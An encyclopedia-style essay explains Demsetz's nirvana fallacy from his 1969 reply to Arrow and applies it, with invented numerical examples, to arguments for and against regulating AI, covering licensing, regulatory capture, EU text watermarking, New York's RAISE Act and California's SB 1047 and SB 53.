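# The nirvana fallacy in debates over regulating AI or leaving it to markets

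## What Demsetz argued against Arrow in 1969

The nirvana fallacy is the error of condemning a real institution for falling short of an ideal when every available alternative is also flawed. The American economist Harold Demsetz set out the idea in a 1969 article about how a society should pay for invention. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it against proposals to regulate the technology, which they say compare a flawed market with a flawless regulator. Other writers, usually without naming Demsetz, make the same complaint about people who reject a law because it would work imperfectly.

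In this debate, regulating AI means passing binding rules specific to AI and having a public body enforce them. The rules might require a developer to test a system before release or to report accidents. Leaving AI to markets means relying on competition, reputation, contracts, insurance, voluntary commitments and general law such as tort (the law under which injured people sue for damages), with no AI-specific statute. These can still reduce risk. For example, an insurer that knows a cheap way to reduce a customer's risk can require it in return for a lower premium, which a Cato Institute article on insurance describes as "a form of privatized safety regulation". Both options have drawbacks and can go wrong, and Demsetz's argument is about how to choose between such options.

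### Arrow's case for public funding

Demsetz was replying to *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, in which the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) asked how far perfect competition leads to the best use of resources when the product is new knowledge. "Best" here means that no change could help one person without hurting another. Arrow thought competition would fall short of this because of risk, the difficulty of owning information, and what he called increasing returns in use.

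Arrow discussed risk at the greatest length. Nobody can predict what a research project will yield, so somebody has to bear the risk of failure. To show how a perfect market would handle this, Arrow imagined contracts he called commodity-options. A wheat farmer, for example, must plant before knowing whether it will rain. Under one contract, buyers pay an agreed sum now, and the farmer delivers a set number of bushels if the rains are good and nothing if they are bad. A second contract covers bad rains. If such a market existed for every good under every "state of nature", meaning every way the uncertain facts might turn out, the farmer could sell the whole crop in advance, whatever its eventual size, and know the farm's revenue on planting day. The risk would pass to buyers more willing to bear it.

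These contracts are easy to confuse with exchange-traded options, and doing so makes Arrow look as if he had overlooked a thriving market. Ordinary futures and options pay out according to market prices, such as the price of wheat, as Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Markets for Price Risk*, whereas Arrow's contracts pay out according to the state of the world, such as whether it rains. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a Fraser Institute chapter on Demsetz, confuses the two when it suggests that the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange in 1973 would have strengthened Demsetz's case.

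Real economies have no full set of commodity-options, only partial substitutes such as insurance and company shares. Arrow argued that insurance stays partial because of what he called the "moral factor", now usually called moral hazard. A person insured against a loss has less reason to prevent it. Someone who could insure a house for more than its value would have a motive for arson, and even a policy for the exact value weakens the motive to guard against fire. Health insurance has a milder effect of the same kind, since it lowers the price patients pay and so leads them to use more care. Acquatella and Marone (2025) note in *The Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard* that economists typically count this as a social cost of insurance. The problem is severe for invention, because an inventor fully insured against failure would have little reason to succeed. Large companies can spread the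 risk over many projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution. Inventors and their backers therefore keep much of the risk and tend to avoid projects that a society able to spread it would undertake.

Information would be hard to own, a problem Arrow calls appropriability, even if nobody minded risk. Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. To collect the full value of the discovery, its owner would have to charge everyone who used the metal for that reason and the next researcher who took the hint and tested chemically related metals, which no workable patent law would allow.

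Knowledge also has increasing returns in use, because once a discovery exists, one more user costs next to nothing. From the standpoint of welfare, everyone should have it for the cost of passing it on. But at that price no firm has a reason to discover anything, and a firm that charges more keeps out people who could have used the knowledge at no cost to anyone else.

Arrow concluded that firms working for profit will spend too little on new knowledge "as compared with an ideal", especially on basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research. He wrote that the best allocation would require the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, to finance the work.

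### Demsetz's reply

In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) conceded that the market does not produce an ideal allocation, but denied that anyone could infer from this what to do about it. He thought Arrow was taking what he called the "nirvana approach", common in the economics of public policy, in which economists look for a gap between the ideal and the real and, if they find one, deduce that the real is inefficient. He contrasted this with the "comparative institution approach", in which economists compare the real arrangements available to see which copes best with the problem. He thought the nirvana approach was especially prone to three fallacies, and he found all of them in Arrow's paper.

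Demsetz called one of Arrow's errors "the grass is always greener". Arrow had examined the market closely, found it flawed, and proposed government finance as the remedy. But whether government would do better, Demsetz wrote, "cannot be ascertained solely by examining the free enterprise solution". Government has to be examined too, and he said that skipping this step was to "call forth perfection by incantation". Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), illustrated the point in her 2019 speech *Alligators in Nirvana* with a story credited to the economist George Stigler. The judge of an opera contest between two singers hears the first make some mistakes and immediately gives the prize to the second, without hearing him sing.

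This is a little hard on Arrow, who did consider some of the problems with government funding. In his last pages he asked how a government would decide how much to spend on research, and admitted that even working out the returns on past spending was formidably difficult. He also asked how it would keep recipients efficient when it pays their costs plus a fixed fee, which he granted "doubtless" leads to abuses. He reported the view of his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that governments are biased against risky inventions and centralise research too much, though better policies could fix the centralisation. The bias against risk ought to have worried Arrow, since his own case against the market starts from its reluctance to take risks.

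Demsetz mentioned these pages but said, in a passage the Fraser Institute chapter quotes, that they do not lead Arrow "to reconsider his allegation of inefficiency in the market". Demsetz seems to be right. Arrow treats the faults of public funding as problems for administrators to solve once the market has been ruled out, and never weighs them against the faults of the market. A defender of Arrow can still say that he worded his claims carefully. Arrow wrote that markets underinvest compared with an ideal and described what the ideal would require, and Demsetz disproves neither statement. But the two statements are not sufficient reason to replace the market with a government programme.

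The fallacy of the free lunch concerns the missing commodity-options. Suppose that running a market in them would cost $10 million a year and that the people who used it to shift their risks would gain $6 million a year (the figures are invented). Society would then be $4 million a year better off without the market. Incomplete adjustment to risk would be a defect only if adjustment were free, so to call the result "nonoptimal" is, in Demsetz's words, "to deny that scarcity is relevant to optimality".

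His argument here is hypothetical. Demsetz *supposed* that the cost exceeded the gain, and observed that this would explain why the markets were missing; he did not measure either one. The Fraser Institute chapter goes further and calls the absence of many commodity-options a market success, which is a claim about actual costs and needs evidence that the supposition does not supply. (Critics have an objection in the same neighbourhood, that by this reasoning whatever exists turns out to be efficient.)

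Demsetz used moral hazard to illustrate the fallacy that "the people could be different". Insurers could cover far more than they do if policyholders were as careful with insurance as without it. But policyholders are less careful, and a standard of efficiency that real people could never meet is no use for judging the institutions they live under. Demsetz proposed treating moral hazard as a cost of supplying insurance, like the cost an employer bears because workers slack off when nobody is watching. He compared insurance to mining, where companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than it is worth. Nobody calls mining inefficient because it is not "complete". Similarly, some risks may be too expensive to insure, and the people who face them may do best to bear them.

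Demsetz said much the same about the dislike of risk. If people would pay to avoid risk, he argued, that taste belongs in the measure of efficiency like their other tastes, and they still have it when they take government jobs. He allowed that a government might be neutral towards risk, but he wanted somebody to show it, and he suspected that politicians have a strong aversion to political risk. His example was the post office, where better service looked technically possible and economically promising, but politicians held back because improvements might lead to layoffs and lose them votes.

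Demsetz concluded less from these arguments than some of his admirers suppose. He wrote that there may well be an arrangement that handles risk better than the market, but that Arrow had not demonstrated one, so Arrow's charge of inefficiency "may well be wrong and certainly is premature". Nor did Demsetz oppose all reform. In a passage near the end, which the blog essay *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) reproduces, he contrasts two proposals. Someone who wants to abolish a legal monopoly can credibly assume that the state can remove it and that the resulting competition will behave fairly predictably. But someone who wants to replace a market because of moral hazard cannot claim to have removed the moral hazard, and cannot yet claim to predict how the government body will behave.

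The contrast rests on a judgement about evidence as well as on logic. Demsetz treated the behaviour of competition as roughly known and that of agencies as largely unknown. That may have been fair in 1969, but it can vary by industry and agency, and his own rule requires evidence for it each time. Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz did not always follow this rule, and finds the nirvana approach in his 1967 paper on property rights.

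### An example with numbers

Suppose we could score every way of governing a technology by its total benefits minus its total costs, including the cost of setting up the arrangement. The ideal scores 100 and the market scores 60. A real regulator, with the staff, budget and political oversight it would actually have, scores either 50 or 75, and we do not yet know which.

One person argues that we should regulate because the market scores 60, which is below 100. That premise is still true if the regulator would score 50, but regulating would then lose 10 points. Another person argues that we should not regulate because the regulator would score at most 75, which is also below 100. If it would score 75, the premise is true, but following the advice forgoes 15 points. Both arguments are invalid because the premise can be true while the conclusion is false, though either conclusion might still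 be correct. To settle the matter, they would have to compare the market's 60 with the regulator's score, which neither has done.

Demsetz wrote that users of the comparative institution approach "may use an ideal norm to provide standards", so long as they measure every practical alternative against it and pick the one likely to come closest. Here the market falls short of the ideal of 100 by 40 points, the weaker regulator by 50 and the stronger one by 25. Comparing the scores directly would give the same ranking, and so would setting the ideal at 200. The ideal is useful because we need some picture of invention, or of AI, going well to decide what to count when we score each option.

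If nobody knows how good the regulator will be, and the chance of getting the weaker one is *p*, the regulator's average score is 50*p* + 75(1 − *p*), or 75 − 25*p*. This is higher than the market's 60 whenever *p* is below 0.6, so someone who cares only about the average should regulate in that case. Estimating *p* requires studying regulators, and more study of how far the market falls below 100 will not help.

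### Two names that are easy to mix up

The argument that ran from 75 to "do not regulate" is an example of the perfect solution fallacy, which means rejecting a proposal because it is imperfect, without asking whether anything better is available. The nirvana approach leaves out the same comparison, and Hazlett calls the two closely related in *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"*, a law review article that uses Demsetz's argument against critics of large technology companies. People who take the nirvana approach condemn an institution as inefficient, usually to argue for changing it, whereas the perfect solution fallacy is used to dismiss a proposed remedy and so favours whatever is already in place. Which side each error helps therefore depends on what is already in place. Once a country has an AI regulator, an opponent who calls it a failure merely because it misses some dangerous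 systems is taking the nirvana approach to a public agency, just as Arrow, on Demsetz's reading, took it to the market.

The term "nirvana fallacy" came later. Demsetz wrote of a nirvana "approach" or "viewpoint" and used "fallacy" only for the three errors he thought it led to. Most economists who discuss the idea now say "nirvana fallacy", according to the Fraser Institute chapter, and Hazlett writes as if Demsetz had used the phrase himself. The later name makes it easy to forget that Demsetz was also recommending a method, which was to compare real alternatives, and that anyone who uses his argument against an opponent must make the same comparison.

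## The charge that AI regulation is compared with an ideal government

In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025), a doctoral researcher in law and public policy, examines proposals to regulate AI for the three fallacies that Demsetz found in Arrow. Zhang also uses Demsetz's term for this kind of reasoning, the nirvana approach. In Zhang's view, policymakers commit the "grass is greener" fallacy when they assume, without checking, that human overseers are more reliable than machines, or that government licensing and audits will control risks better than companies do. They commit the "free lunch" fallacy when they propose rules without counting what the rules cost, and the "people could be different" fallacy when they hold AI to a standard of no risk or full explainability that humans do not meet.

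Zhang gives examples of each, so a reader can check them. Some hold up better than others.

### Zhang's examples

The point about human oversight is logically sound. An algorithm's mistakes are no reason to put a person in charge of it unless the person corrects more mistakes than they add. In a footnote, Zhang reports that Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found that "people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making", but Green uses those words to describe the assumption behind the policies he criticises. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms, compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms effectively. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition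 system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but typically to detain people whom the algorithm would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green's actual finding helps Zhang more than the misquoted one does. But Green's remedy would not please an opponent of regulation. He rejects leaving the decision to the algorithm alone. Instead, he wants an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, produce evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. In other words, Green examined the humans as Zhang asks and came out in favour of stricter rules. (His scheme needs the same examination, since it depends on agencies and the public reviewing algorithms well.)

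On licensing and audits, Zhang refers only to "some researchers" and cites none of them, so nobody can check whether they skipped the comparison.

The example of a free lunch is Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023. Zhang says that it sets a "zero-risk standard", and that its drafters did not realise it would turn ChatGPT into a "'Sorry'GPT" that refuses to answer. "Zero-risk" fits the article's flat prohibitions. Services may not generate content that incites subversion of the state, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or falls into several other forbidden classes, and the text makes no allowance for error. But the term overstates the article's other demands, which require providers to take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and to make generated content more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft had required the content to be true and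 accurate, but the regulators dropped that wording.

Whether the predicted chilling occurred depends on what we count. Chinese companies kept building chatbots under the measures, and one of them, DeepSeek, drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025. The industry's growth doesn't show that the measures did no harm, since it might have grown faster without them. Chinese chatbots also refuse many political questions, which harms the people who ask. But the authorities hardly overlooked that harm, because suppressing such answers was the purpose of the ban.

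Zhang also criticises a proposal for a legal duty on language models to tell the truth, saying it assumes "a parallel world where people never produce careless speech". The proposal, from a 2024 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, would require providers to *reduce* careless speech, meaning plausible and confident answers that contain subtle errors. It draws on existing duties in science, education, archives and libraries. People in those fields have these duties even though they make mistakes, so the charge fails as stated. Zhang could make the narrower objection that most speakers have no such duty, and that somebody has to show that a chatbot is more like a librarian than like someone chatting with a neighbour.

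Explainability is a better example. Zhang quotes John Zerilli and colleagues, who found that some policies require a level of transparency from machines that is sometimes unattainable, but only ordinary reasons from human decision-makers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, agree that existing methods struggle to explain modern AI systems, and add that requiring explanations may make the systems less accurate. But American law already requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they refused the loan. A rule that required the same of a lender's AI system would hold it to the human standard, and only a rule that required more would involve the nirvana fallacy.

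Zhang closes by saying that the essay "does not challenge any specific proposal conclusion", only the thinking behind the proposals. This is the right limit for such an argument, but it means the essay is not evidence against licensing, audits or any other rule. To make a case against a particular rule, we need to know how it would work in practice.

### Why a real regulator may differ from the one in the bill

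A legislature can order an agency to make AI safe even if the agency doesn't know how. Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly from Stanford, examined whether the technology exists to comply with four popular proposals and whether government has the institutions to enforce them.

The simplest form of AI regulation is disclosure, in which companies publish information about their systems. The companies do most of the work, but some rules require them to report things nobody knows, such as what effects a system will have, and an agency without experts cannot tell whether the reports are true. Registration, in which companies report to the government, requires a definition of which systems are covered, and those may not be the riskiest ones. It can also burden academic and open-source researchers, who supply much of what the public knows about large models.

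Licensing is harder still, because the agency must decide in advance what counts as safe, and a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers also update their models often, so the agency must decide which updates need a new licence. Guha and colleagues expect evasion, and they worry that the cost of a licence would favour large companies, which might also lobby for requirements that keep competitors out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has successfully licensed AI in medical devices, approving 950 by August 2024, but these have much narrower uses than a chatbot. For now, the argument about general licensing in the United States is mostly about a hypothetical agency. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators but, according to a Hoover Institution paper, expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

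New York City requires bias audits of AI that employers use in hiring. The law was to take effect in January 2023, but auditors had no agreed standard for what to measure. After many comments and requests for clarification, the city delayed enforcement twice and published its final rule only in April 2023. Disagreements about what the rule requires continued after that.

Zhang cites Guha and colleagues for the claim that government may be badly placed to reduce AI risks. They supply evidence for this claim but still see a role for government. They recommend a system for reporting AI accidents, like those for aircraft and medicines, and a body to oversee private auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies. They advise against a single new agency for all AI. They also ask whether a rule outside AI law would do better. To reduce the risk of AI helping to make biological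 weapons, for instance, regulators could tighten checks on the laboratories that would have to produce the pathogens. Guha and colleagues compare several possible rules with one another, so the weakness of licensing is a reason to prefer incident reporting, which needs less expertise to run.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that regulators would make mistakes even with enough experts. Only the companies have much of the information regulators need, such as how users behave and how firms weigh different risks. Regulators therefore ask the companies, and the largest ones have an interest in recommending rules that they can meet and their competitors cannot. Large firms also have far more at stake in the details of a rule than any individual voter, so they spend more to influence it. The result is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules or the agency that should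 control them. Dickinson calls proposing laws as if these constraints did not exist the "Nirvana Fallacy", a term he attributes to Demsetz.

Dickinson's main example of capture is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators feared that voters would approve it. They hurriedly passed their own law to forestall it, relying partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. He argues that the industry tried to shape the bill rather than block it, and obtained weaker provisions and favourable definitions. Large firms could also absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. When California later set up an agency to enforce its privacy rules, big technology companies commented on draft rules, funded white papers and hired former officials.

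Yet Dickinson grants that the law "did meaningfully expand user rights" and prompted other places to consider similar laws. This weakens his later claim that the choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be", because on his own account California got something in between, weaker than the law's supporters hoped but stronger than what the state had before. A captured regulator can fall well short of the ideal and still do better than the market. To show that California's did worse, Dickinson would have to weigh the privacy people gained against the competition they lost, which he does not attempt.

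Dickinson also worries about enforcement. No agency can pursue every violation, so officials have to choose, and they may choose for the sake of politics, publicity or a future job in the industry. He mentions allegations that the tax authorities targeted conservative groups under President Obama, though he also cites a review that found they had followed proper procedures. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a clearer case of a law being applied beyond its original purpose. Congress passed it in 1986 to catch hackers and extended it in 1996 to practically any computer on the internet. Prosecutors and employers could then argue that it covered people who merely broke workplace rules on computer use, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021.

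Officials can also be too cautious. If the FDA approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, the public blames the agency, but hardly anyone notices the patients who suffer while it delays a beneficial drug. Dickinson thinks this may explain why the agency is so strict.

These theories predict opposite failures. Under capture, an AI regulator would be too lenient with large developers, while under fear of blame it would be too strict. Each theory is plausible for some agencies, but together they can explain almost any failure, and neither shows how badly a particular regulator would fail. Any predicted failure of government still has to be compared with the market's own failures. Dickinson's preferred alternative, the common law, needs the same scrutiny.

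### An agency that drifts

Established interests outside the AI industry might capture a regulator too. The policy writer Dean Ball described how this could happen in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay about California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. Ball does not use Demsetz's term, but he also argues for looking at the agency as it would really operate. He assumes that AI will eventually threaten the income of politically powerful groups and that regulators respond to political pressure.

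In Ball's scenario, the state creates an agency to prevent catastrophes, and none occur. Its staff have little to do except file safety paperwork, and they want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents begin teaching their children at home with AI or choosing cheaper private schools that use it. Public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The agency has no authority over education, but it regulates the models these parents use and has the expertise that legislators want. It also depends on the legislators for its budget. So the staff reread the developer's safety certificate and decide that its assurances may be inadequate. They send a stern letter, then demand internal records, and perhaps the state sues. The following year, the grateful legislators give the agency more staff and wider powers.

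The story is more believable because it doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. But it depends on a series of events, any of which might not happen, and Ball doesn't estimate how likely the whole series is. Unions can also lobby legislators directly, with or without an AI agency, so only part of the harm comes from having the agency.

A reader of the Hyperdimensional essay accepted most of this and still favoured a modest law. If a scandal breaks when no agency exists, the reader replied, politicians will pass a law in a panic, and it will probably be broader and worse, with all the same bad incentives. This changes the comparison, because rejecting a law today may not prevent one in five years.

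Suppose, using invented scores again, that having no AI law is worth 60, a modest law with an agency that drifts is worth 55, and a law passed in panic is worth 40. Let *s* be the chance of a panic if there is no law now. Waiting is worth 60(1 − *s*) + 40*s*, or 60 − 20*s*, on average. If the modest law would prevent a panic, it is better than waiting when *s* is above 0.25, even though Ball is right about the agency. If it would only halve the chance of a panic, it is better when *s* is above 0.4. The disagreement between Ball and the reader depends on *s*, and neither gives a value for it.

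### The cost of marking AI text

A recent European rule shows how hard it is to count costs in advance. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems until 2 December, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. One signatory, Anthropic, set off a dispute that August when it announced that it would watermark text from its chatbot, Claude.

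Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. When several words would do equally well, a language model chooses among them at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice, and anyone with the key can check whether a long enough passage fits the pattern. Anthropic says this has no practical effect on quality or price. Google DeepMind, which published the technique, found no significant difference in how users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

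Critics complain that the watermark harms users. Masnick (2026) argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* that people hostile to AI will use it to accuse honest writers of cheating. The watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If Claude translates a person's own work, the translation is marked too, though light proofreading may leave too little of the watermark to detect. Someone who wants to deceive readers can rewrite the text to avoid detection, and CREATe, a British research centre, reports that a developer has already released a tool that he says removes the watermark.

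The lawmakers did consider some of the burdens. Article 50 lets providers consider the cost of implementation, and it exempts help with standard editing. As Masnick acknowledges, the code of practice does not require marks on text that a model has only corrected or translated. Anthropic marks such text anyway, and does so worldwide, saying it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark by region, which Masnick doubts. Part of the burden therefore comes from how one company complies. But a realistic estimate of a rule's burden has to include such choices, since companies will often do what is simplest for them rather than the minimum the law requires.

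There are also benefits. Borak (2026), in *Anthropic's new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance*, suggests that the marks could help other businesses meet their own obligations and help publishers cope with large numbers of AI-written books. Masnick thinks the benefit is small because the deepfakes that the rule was meant to guard against have not become much of a problem, but he offers little data.

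The false accusations he complains about also need to be compared with those that already happen. People now accuse writers of using AI based on commercial detectors, which look for habits of style, and Guha and colleagues cite research showing that some of these tools are inaccurate and biased against non-native English speakers. A watermark might add to the false accusations, or it might prevent some by providing better evidence. We would need to know which happens more often to judge the rule by its effect on honest writers.

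## The charge that opponents of AI regulation assume ideal markets, courts or laws

Opponents of a proposed AI rule can idealise their preferred alternative, just as supporters can idealise an agency. Some are waiting for a better law, while others trust the courts or competition between companies.

### Waiting for a better law

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, describes a puzzling habit among writers he admires. They agree that AI could cause mass-casualty disasters and that some law should target them, but when a legislature considers such a law, they oppose it. His examples are New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had just passed, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation, argues roughly as follows:

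1. Critics fault these bills for vague terms, weak enforcement and uneven burdens, but such faults would count against any law.
2. On these same points, the two bills are better than most AI bills.
3. The better federal law that the critics want is not on offer.
4. Rejecting the bills will therefore probably lead to a worse law or to none.
5. Either result would be very bad when the aim is to prevent mass deaths.

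Salib accuses the critics of the perfect solution fallacy, which is different from Demsetz's nirvana approach. He doesn't name the fallacy or mention Demsetz.

Both bills were narrow. The 2025 version of RAISE applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety plan and keep "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed or seriously injured 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that a model could not cause $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure or a mass-casualty event involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

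Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, comes closest to the reasoning Salib describes. He concludes that RAISE does not fulfil "the ideal aims of AI regulation". A $10 million fine might be a minor expense for a large developer but ruin a small one. An understaffed attorney general might pursue small developers because their lawyers are weaker. Nobody agrees on which protections are "reasonable", and there are too few qualified auditors for the yearly audits he says the bill requires. Frazier wants a federal approach instead, but he doesn't show that it would avoid these problems. A federal law would also need auditors and someone to decide what "reasonable" means.

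In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) raise some similar objections to SB 1047. They ask what it means for a model to "cause" damage, and whether a state with a $60 billion deficit could hire the experts it needed. But the objection they consider most fundamental is that California would be deciding how much AI risk to accept on behalf of Americans who cannot vote there. That objection applies only to state laws, not to every law, so Salib's first premise does not cover it.

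Salib answers that a preference for federal law is a rule of thumb, to be dropped when no federal law is coming. He adds that if state laws later become a burden, Congress can still override them, which lawyers call preemption. Ball and Rozenshtein had argued against both points a year earlier. They thought that Congress's inaction might be "a deliberate choice", in which case a state that acts is overruling the country. They also thought it unwise to delay preemption until state laws became a burden, because AI companies plan investments years ahead and even a short delay could be costly.

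Some invented scores show where the disagreement lies. Suppose that having no law is worth 60, the state bill 65 and a good federal law 75, and that *f* is the chance that Congress passes the federal law. Rejecting the state bill is then worth 60 + 15*f* on average. Passing it is worth 65 + 10*f*, which is higher whenever *f* is below 1. So the chance of federal action, whether small or large, is not in itself a reason to reject the bill. Evidence that the state law makes a good federal law less likely would justify rejection. If passing the bill cut the chance from 60% to 30%, rejecting it would be better, by 69 to 68. The critics could also show that the state bill is worth less than 60, but they would have to compare it with having no law.

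### The forecasts after eighteen months

RAISE became law in a different form from the one Salib defended. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a follow-up bill that would bring it largely into line with a newer California law. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is mostly about disclosure. The table compares the bill that Salib and Frazier discussed with the terms reported in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and by the law firm Alston & Bird.

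| | RAISE in June 2025 | RAISE from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers spending at least $100 million on training | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Disaster it targets | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
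| Main duties | Publish a safety plan and keep appropriate safeguards | Publish safety information and report critical incidents within 72 hours; the largest developers also register |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Salib called the bill a bird in the hand, but the governor had not yet signed it, and industry groups were campaigning against it. The fair comparison was between no law and the law likely to emerge. The maximum fines in the law that did emerge were a tenth of those in the bill. Salib could reply that the weaker law is still better than none.

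California is a better test of what happens when a bill fails. A year after vetoing SB 1047, the governor signed a lighter law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Supporters of SB 1047 can call SB 53 the worse law that Salib predicted, while opponents can say they were right to wait.

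Salib also expected states to copy a good law rather than write incompatible ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. But California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with New York's 72 hours, and Illinois will also require audits. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines, so the patchwork is much milder than the critics feared, at least among laws on catastrophic risk.

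Salib was partly right about Washington. Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, but it has not banned state AI laws either. The Center for American Progress (2025) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored a compromise that would have blocked state AI laws for five years, then turned against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. President Trump later signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, none of the main attempts at preemption since then has been a statute.

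Salib did not foresee that the administration would start to act on safety itself. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock says that in practice this meant withdrawing the model altogether. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also drafted a bill with federal rules on transparency and auditing. Bullock calls it the best federal framework yet proposed, though he opposed the draft as written because it would preempt too many state laws for three years. So a plausible version of the better federal law existed in draft about a year after Salib doubted that anyone would offer it soon.

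Some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53, so in this case a state law gave Congress something to build on. By late November, Trahan wanted the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. This is some evidence against the fear that state laws would get in the way of a good federal one, but it doesn't bear on Ball and Rozenshtein's other worry, lost investment.

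### Trusting competition

Zhang accuses regulators of the nirvana approach, and in the same essay claims that under "sufficient market forces" AI companies will keep improving their models and reducing their risks "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". Just before this, Zhang says only that self-regulation sometimes works, especially when users can see the improvement and the public wants it. That weaker claim is reasonable, but the stronger one depends on what "sufficient" means. If market forces count as sufficient only when they make companies reduce risks, the stronger claim is true by definition and gives no information about existing markets.

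Zhang's references don't settle this. One is Zhang's own earlier article on regulating what chatbots say. The other is a pair of chapters in a book by Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi on "free market mythology". That is an odd choice, although a book critical of markets can still describe cases where competition works.

Competition reduces a risk only if customers can tell a safer product from a riskier one, can switch to it, and bear enough of the harm to care. These conditions hold fairly well when a chatbot invents court cases. A lawyer who relies on it may be humiliated in front of a judge, and will then look for a more accurate chatbot. But if a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims never chose the model, so they cannot punish its developer by switching. The customer who wanted the pathogen would prefer the less safe model, and ordinary customers cannot tell from using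 a chatbot how well its developer guards against such misuse.

The gap can be large even when customers are perfectly informed. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand (these figures are invented too). The precaution prevents an average of $100 million of harm a year, so it is worth its cost. But if customers would suffer only a tenth of the harm, the added safety is worth only $10 million a year to them, and a developer that cared only about profit would not take the precaution.

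Real developers may care about more than profit, and some do more than they have to. SB 53 requires little detail in the safety documents that developers publish. Bullock describes xAI's document as bare-bones but says that its competitors typically provide more. This fits Zhang's modest claim, although xAI faces the same market and did not go beyond the minimum. It is also hard to know whether the others were responding to customers, staff, investors or the prospect of stricter laws.

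Competition can also make safety worse. Under the Illinois law, AI companies will choose and pay the auditors who check them. The law has not yet taken effect, but Bullock expects auditors to compete by giving their clients as little trouble as possible. The reasoning is the same as before, since the people a lax audit would endanger don't hire the auditor.

### Leaving harm to the courts

Dickinson, who uses Demsetz's argument against regulators, would rely mainly on the general law that courts already apply, which he shows reaches further than people might expect. ChatGPT once falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson argues that such cases need no new law, because defamation depends on whether someone was at fault in publishing a false and damaging statement, whoever or whatever composed it. Similarly, the maker of a self-driving car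 is liable for a defective design, and a careless human driver for negligence.

He admits that some cases are harder, such as when a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can find the mistake in its neural network. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, or hold the maker liable without proof of fault. They could also presume carelessness when that kind of accident rarely happens without it, and make the company prove otherwise. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated on their own, a court let the claims proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software bug. The ruling is good evidence that courts can adapt, at least when everyone knows which product was involved.

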